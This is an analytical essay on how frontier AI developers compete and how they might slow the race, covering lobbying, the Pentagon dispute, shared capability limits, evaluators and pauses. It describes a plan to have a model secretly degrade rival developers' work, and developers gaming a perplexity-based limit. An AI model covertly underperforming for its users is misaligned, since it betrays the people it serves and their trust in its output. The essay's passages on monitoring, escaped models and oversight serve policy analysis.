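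Anthropic went further when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, quotes the document that accompanied the launch. If a customer appeared to be using Fable to develop frontier language models, Anthropic would make it less effective at the task without telling them, for instance by altering their request or steering the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It said it feared speeding up other developers whose systems posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic soon backed down, and Fable would instead pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

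The same decision can seem motivated by safety or by business. In a newsletter that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson said he saw a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while Anthropic's staff and admirers saw a regrettable safety decision. Without the safety claim, openly refusing to help a competitor is still ordinary, but selling a customer a tool and secretly making it work badly is not, so only the hidden version of the decision needed the safety argument.

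The hidden version fails the test of necessity, because Anthropic could refuse such requests openly, as it then did. Secrecy would have made the limits harder to evade, but that gain has to outweigh the harm if every company did the same. Researchers, including safety researchers whose experiments resemble the development of a new model, would have to wonder whether any model they used was secretly spoiling their work. The rule also fit its stated purpose poorly because, as Thompson quotes it, it applied to frontier development in general and made no exception for developers whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's.

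Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese firms is easier to defend, because the company is open about it. Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, and that the aim was to defend America's lead. A company may choose its customers, and giving up that much revenue is at least evidence that its stated reason is sincere.

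### Advertisements and hiring raids

During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran advertisements in which chatbots broke off from giving personal advice to promote products. The slogan was that ads were coming to AI, but not to Claude. OpenAI was preparing to put ads in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had said it would never run ads that way. Anthropic's stated reason was that advertising doesn't belong in conversations where people think through private matters.

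Mocking a competitor is normal in advertising, and exaggerating for a joke is mostly harmless. But if the advertisement misled people about what OpenAI planned, Anthropic's safety record would not excuse it, because ads in a chatbot have too little connection to the chance of catastrophe. Misleading the public about a competitor also hurts a safety-minded company more than it hurts other companies, since it needs people to believe its warnings about AI.

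The political advertising has been harsher. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million. It spent some of that money attacking Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. The group says that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and help China. OpenAI says that it doesn't fund the group. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Spending on elections is legal for both sides and common in other industries. Each side can also argue that the other's money forced it to spend, and if both accept that argument, both will spend more.

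Workers are entitled to change jobs, so a generous offer to a rival's staff wrongs nobody, even if it hurts the company they leave. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive accused him of exaggerating. Meta said it wanted a small, very talented team to build "personal superintelligence", and didn't claim to be the safer company. Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't match such offers for individual employees because that would be unfair to their colleagues.

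A company that claims to be safer has a particular reason to be careful about whom it recruits. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, with risks of catastrophe of 10 and 12 percent. The safer one hires away its rival's safety team, which lowers the risk by two points wherever it works. The risks are now 8 and 14 percent. The overall risk is still 11 percent, but the safety edge has grown from two points to six. The developer can now use the break-even formula to justify three times as much haste, though the world is no safer.

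Something like this may have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic, without any raid. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, and Thompson thinks OpenAI resolved its conflict over its mission partly by losing "huge amounts of talent" to Anthropic. OpenAI lost little safety when people who were no longer effective there left, so their moves probably lowered the total risk. The move of a safety researcher who was still winning arguments at OpenAI may not have lowered it.

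### Money from authoritarian states

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said the Gulf states had a very large amount of capital and that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead another in February 2026. MGX had invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Gulf funds have also backed xAI.

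Many respectable companies take Gulf money, so doing so may count as ordinary business. It is harder for Anthropic to justify than for the others, because its case for speed relies so heavily on keeping powerful AI away from authoritarian governments. A stake without voting rights gives an investor far less than control of a model. But the investor still has some influence if the company expects to need its money again, a danger Amodei also acknowledged.

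His reasoning also works badly if every developer adopts it. A developer that takes the money alone gains on its rivals, but if all of them take it, none gains much, and the same few governments own part of every leading AI company. Amodei in effect conceded this in his message, where he blamed a collective failure to keep such money out for each company's position. This makes keeping the money out a candidate for an agreement between the companies. His reasoning is a weak justification for being the first to take it, though by 2025 Anthropic was not the first.

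### Lobbying and the leaked bill

Lobbying for a law that burdens everyone equally shows whether a company wants itself and its competitors to be accountable to anyone, though it isn't harsh treatment of a rival. In 2024, Saunders faulted both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, on this over SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Anthropic persuaded legislators to drop a new state body that would have advised on frontier models, arguing that the body's mandate was vague and that it might harm start-ups. Saunders thought a company that favoured expert government should have tried to improve the body. He judged OpenAI's conduct much worse, because the company warned of dire consequences without proposing any amendments.

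OpenAI has since put forward its own federal plan. It published the plan on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It has also been aggressive towards critics. In 2025 it served Calvin's organisation, Encode, with a legal demand for documents. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to him at home during dinner, and that it asked for his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said that Encode had supported Musk's lawsuit and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that this didn't seem great. A litigant may ask who is funding its opponents, but private messages about a state safety law have little to do with that.

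Anthropic's reputation on policy suffered most in October 2026. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

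In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves and be paid by AI companies. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but, as Calvin pointed out, the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

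Anthropic at first stood by the text. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces a later, longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's policy proposals in the form of a bill, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He called the power to halt a model substantial, said that courts should guard against its abuse, and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. In December Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned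 AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The worry about abuse has some basis. In June the government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't specify the danger, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for all its customers. Mowshowitz also takes the possibility of abuse seriously, but argues that when a mistake may be irreversible, the government has to take a model down first and argue about it later. A quick hearing afterwards would protect a company against an arbitrary order without requiring a court to consider only one side's losses.

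The draft is also hard to reconcile with the argument for staying ahead. A developer that feared its rivals' recklessness would want somebody to be able to stop them, and this bill would have protected a careless competitor's model as well as Anthropic's own. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had said in June that it wanted state rules left alone unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals, and the draft departed from that position. Incompetence may explain this better than cynicism, if Amodei really hadn't read the draft. But the lobbyists who wrote it knew what their employer stood for, and they seem to have favoured the company where its exposure conflicted with the public's.

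### Did refusing the Pentagon make a difference?

A dispute between Anthropic and the American government in early 2026 was an unusually clear test of Glover's question about side effects. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Amodei until 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Amodei said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and that the law had not kept pace with AI's use in surveillance. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the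 department move to another supplier.

On 27 February the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Axios concluded that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

OpenAI denied that it had signed the terms Anthropic had turned down. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It says OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and have its engineers involved. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from independently directing weapons only where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the government to offer every company the same terms, and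 opposed the label on Anthropic. Taking a contract that a competitor has lost is ordinary business, and few companies would have spoken up for the loser. Still, by signing so fast, OpenAI removed most of the pressure on the department to compromise. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman soon called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

Later events suggest that Anthropic's refusal had some effect. On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA couldn't use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI might have asked for all this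 anyway, since Altman had told staff before signing that the government would accept his red lines, according to Fortune (2026). But the first contract lacked the surveillance wording, which was added only after Anthropic's refusal had made it a public issue. The ban has loopholes, such as the word "intentionally", and the refusal brought no similar change on weapons.

The refusal also had effects that Anthropic can't have wanted. In March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic says the affair has cost it billions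 of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

So the first supplier's refusal made a difference, some of it good and some bad, and nobody could have predicted the balance in February. The second supplier worked under different terms from those the department had demanded of the first, partly because the first had refused in public. This makes it harder to claim with confidence that if one company refuses, another will do the same work on the same terms.

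Anthropic's decision is also hard to reconcile with the usual argument for its existence. If the likelihood of a worse replacement were enough to justify taking part, Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms and tried to be the more scrupulous supplier. Instead it refused, as Williams thought George might. A consistent explanation is that the department was asking it to give up the restrictions that made it the better supplier. George would have had no reason to take the job if the laboratory had required him to match the other man's zeal. But a developer that accepts this explanation must apply the same reasoning to racing, and ask at each step whether keeping up now means giving up the precautions that made its presence worthwhile.

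### Does believing in its own safety give a company licence?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, connects these episodes in his June essay. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it aggressively pursue its business interests and even defy the government. Its new rule to keep customers' data for 30 days, its plan to weaken Fable for rival developers, and its clash with the Pentagon all had a safety rationale. He says these justifications work because Anthropic's people sincerely believe them, which excuses "decision after decision" that outsiders find cynical or naive. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which presents self-serving choices as good for its users and is often right. He is more worried about people with that kind of certainty building superintelligence, because customers can do without a smartphone.

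Thompson goes too far when he infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, and that its leaders therefore want power over everything and everyone. Many companies with no mission decline to help competitors, and doing so is very different from denying their right to exist. The Pentagon dispute is also evidence against his theory that safety reliably coincides with profit. Anthropic could have kept the contract by conceding, but it gave up a great deal of money to limit what its own product would do.

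The best answer to him is that Anthropic itself proposed in June that governments have the last word, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company that wanted the final say over AI would hardly propose giving the state a veto over its models. Anthropic could also object to that month's order without contradicting its proposal, since a company can want a lawful procedure and still resist an unexplained command. But the leaked draft, four months later, made the veto so hard to use that this answer became much less convincing. Whether it becomes convincing again will depend on what Anthropic's revised bill says.

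Even then, sincerity would do little to settle whether the conduct was justified. The appeals court in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law on supply chain risks "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That is a sensible way to judge a company's treatment of its rivals, whether or not the ruling was right. It also suggests that letting outsiders see the conduct early enough to object would limit the licence that Thompson describes. Anthropic had published its plan to secretly weaken Fable, so critics could attack it, and the company changed course within days. But it had kept the draft bill confidential, and promised to rewrite it only after somebody leaked it.

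## What could a developer that thinks itself safer do instead?

A developer that thinks itself safer has options besides racing and leaving AI to companies it trusts less. It can slow down alone, promise to slow down if others do, agree with rivals on a common measure of capability, ask for a binding law, or let outsiders watch its work and report on it. Most of these options are meant to lower the risk no matter who finishes first, while racing helps only by changing who does. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI tried or proposed some version of each in November 2026.

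### Slowing down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) lists some of this work. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than a hundred others. It is also cleaning its training data and moving its most sensitive models to restricted computers that are harder to steal from.

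Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. This prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, and gives staff some time to study the new model first.

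Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The 14-day wait gains more time because it recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions.

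If the estimates are roughly right, the six-week delay is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, but also less dangerous. A careful company that fears being overtaken can accept losing three days, even if CA23 is right that its lead is less than a month. Most of the benefit would then come from the reassigned staff's work, which could continue after training resumes.

A voluntary delay is also hard for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows when training would otherwise have started. Amodei made his announcement eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion, too late to hurt the share sale, and a reputation for restraint helps the company recruit. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may object to the next delay.

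### Promising to slow down if others do

Slowing down alone is much riskier for a company than promising to slow down only if its rivals do. The Chicago model gives some reason to expect rivals to respond to a promise of restraint, if they believe it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar on 22 November. Developers would commit not to exceed a shared capability limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once the milestone was reached, the industry would set another limit. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027,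 and that capabilities might then improve faster than safety work.

Altman and Brockman followed eight days later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with the limit rising as safety improves. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each new capability threshold. The first principle applies even to AI that does what its makers intend because, as InfoQ explains it, people may be unable in practice to control a system they can't understand.

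A common limit makes racing less attractive, because the company that reaches it first has to wait while the others catch up. This wait also favours whoever is behind. If the leader is three months ahead and the safety milestone takes three months, the leader loses its whole advantage. OpenAI may have had this in mind, since Karpf and others thought Anthropic was winning. But Anthropic should also welcome such a limit if it wants the lead mainly for safety work, because it would have time for that work without needing a lead.

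The proposals require no sacrifice from OpenAI until somebody specifies the limits. Its 2018 promise to stop competing and assist a rival showed that a promise means little if the developer making it decides when it applies. A developer that races only because others do could publish exact terms for stopping. It would name the rivals that had to join, the capability at which everyone would stop, and the evidence it would accept that they had stopped. Rivals could then accept the offer or explain what was wrong with it, and outsiders could see who had refused.

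### A common measure

Any agreement of this kind needs a way to tell when a company has reached the limit. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower is better, and a model that typically gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI published losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for later models.

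Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. The argument for using loss is that it tracks general ability, so no one has to guess in advance which dangerous skill to test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he admits that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

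The choice of measure could also have favoured OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their average losses are 0.76 and 0.58, so the second model appears to be far past Pachocki's danger zone although it is no more capable. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to correct and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet. One possible correction is to divide the loss by the number of characters instead and test every model on the same text.

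Training done after pre-training is harder to correct for. In this stage, called post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's losses show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have missed most of what made AI more powerful in those years.

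A company could also game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. More fundamentally, Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on finished models lets research continue, so companies would accumulate better methods while they waited and could leap ahead once the limit was lifted. Stein-Perlman and Lifland prefer to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. This would directly slow the search for better methods, although inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

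Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer to what a cap on research would need, but they depend heavily on definitions, such as what counts as research done by AI.

Zarkesh, who saw OpenAI's disclosure as an olive branch, stressed that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Its main rival, Anthropic, did so twelve days later, on 4 December. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve "in kind", while arguing that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also says that he is eager to work on shared measures. Sharing a loss curve, even a closely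 guarded one, is far easier than stopping a training run, but the exchange is still evidence against assuming that rivals will never return restraint.

### Writing it into law

Companies can abandon promises, and the most reckless company may never make any. According to InfoQ, Amodei argues that even if most frontier companies are careful, one that drops its safeguards could endanger the public, so the rules eventually have to be law. His November outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

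He also suggests that the law require a wait like Anthropic's. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

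Who would benefit depends on which model a new one must surpass to trigger the wait. If it is the company's own previous model, every company waits and the leader stays ahead. If it is the best model anywhere, only the company that advances the frontier has to wait, and a rival three months behind could almost catch up. A wait also slows a company that relies heavily on AI for its research, as Anthropic does, more than one with more human researchers.

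Karpf objected that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require the testing and auditing it already does. In November, David Sacks made a more specific charge against Anthropic's draft bill, which had defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Sacks put the true frontier at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and pointed out that the California and New York laws start at 10^26. He said that under the bill, a start-up that adapted someone else's freely available model might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators that only large companies can afford.

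According to InfoQ, Amodei says the rules Anthropic supports fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies. Legislators could ensure this by applying the most expensive duties only to companies with large revenues, as California's SB 53 does.

Passing a law takes longer than making a promise, and lobbyists can weaken the law before it passes. In October Anthropic's lobbyist Anthony Cimino wrote, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces, that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Using the power to block models would also require disputed judgements about risk. Lifland thinks these are unavoidable, but would rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Lotz reports that in November Amodei said any federal bill should mainly set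 a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. This is a clear improvement on the leaked draft, which would have overridden much of state law.

### Outsiders with the power to report

Most of these measures need somebody inside the company to check them. Outsiders can't see whether a company used a new model for research on day 10 of a 14-day wait, but an evaluator with access to its systems might be able to. Evaluators could also assure rivals that a promised slowdown is real.

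In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to the assessment, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on them.

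That freedom matters, because without it readers would have assumed the published evidence was complete. Anthropic's reason for withholding some evidence is respectable, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race. But almost anything that would let a rival confirm Anthropic's progress might also help the rival catch up, so a company can use this reason to hide whatever it likes. Evaluators could partly solve this if the same ones saw the evidence at every company and told each company only whether the others were keeping the agreement.

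Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent without legal backing. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company might earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, and he expects them to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. METR's candour about the redactions suggests that it has stayed independent so far. Amodei's proposal to make evaluators compulsory would address part of Karpf's objection, provided that companies couldn't choose or dismiss them.

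### Could the companies legally agree?

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A safety motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Courts are more lenient about joint safety standards, so an agreement on how to test models is probably legally safer than one on how fast to improve them.

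The main antitrust risk is a private agreement between companies on pace. A company that slows down on its own has agreed to nothing, so Anthropic could delay its training and adopt its 14-day wait without asking anyone. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that restricts competition, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. The risk of a private agreement may be why, in Kaplan's description of Pachocki's proposal, companies would "individually" adopt common limits, although a court could still find an agreement behind matching decisions.

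Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, since a company can improve its own safeguards without a waiver but might need one to agree with competitors on a limit to how fast they develop AI. A waiver could also serve the companies' own interests. If the leading developers could legally agree to improve their products more slowly, they could spend less on research while charging customers the same, and they could use the talks to discuss prices.

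Regulators could instead publish guidance on what companies may discuss. Guidance would be quicker to issue than a new law and easier to withdraw if companies abused it. But it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against any agreement on pace that the government hadn't ordered.

### Should it ask for a pause?

Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong) thinks such a developer should do far more than delay for a few weeks. He isn't sure whether a developer can be justified in building a technology that threatens everyone because it expects to do so more safely than others would. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

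This argument applies even if a developer's safety edge is real. The developer's excuse for adding risk is that others leave it no choice, and it can't fairly use that excuse if it does little to change that. A frontier company also has unusual power over its circumstances, because it is one of the competitors that everybody else says they can't stop. Requiring it to do "everything in your power" may ask too much, since a chief executive could always give another speech. A more moderate version would still require a company to lobby for a slowdown at least as hard as it lobbies for its commercial interests. By that standard, Amodei's November essay counts in Anthropic's favour, but the leaked bill counts heavily against the company.

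Lifland sets out a plan that goes much further than Amodei's. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. It then wants to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race anyway. Even then, it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

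Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His November essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. The first is a strong objection to a permanent American pause but a weaker one to Lifland's plan, which resumes development if China won't cooperate. Any pause would also delay the benefits, and some people would die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner. That justifies going ahead only if the extra time wouldn't reduce the risk enough to outweigh those deaths.

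Most of the disagreement is about his third reason. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that even an extra year or two would help a lot. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI's help on safety research, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The democracies might gain enough time by slowing down within their lead if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, no company can gain enough time by being ahead, and the United States would need a deal to do so.

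A pause is also risky, because China could use the time to catch up. An agreement would need inspections that both governments trusted, and American companies would have an interest in declaring the talks a failure. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's hawkish views on China and its competitors have already made cooperation harder. Still, the White House has made a little progress by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in his essay.

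A single company can't arrange an international deal, but it can say publicly what deal it would accept. Hassabis said at Davos in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei could go further by naming the conditions under which Anthropic would stop and asking both governments to bring them about. If he is right that a pause is infeasible, the offer would do Anthropic very little harm.
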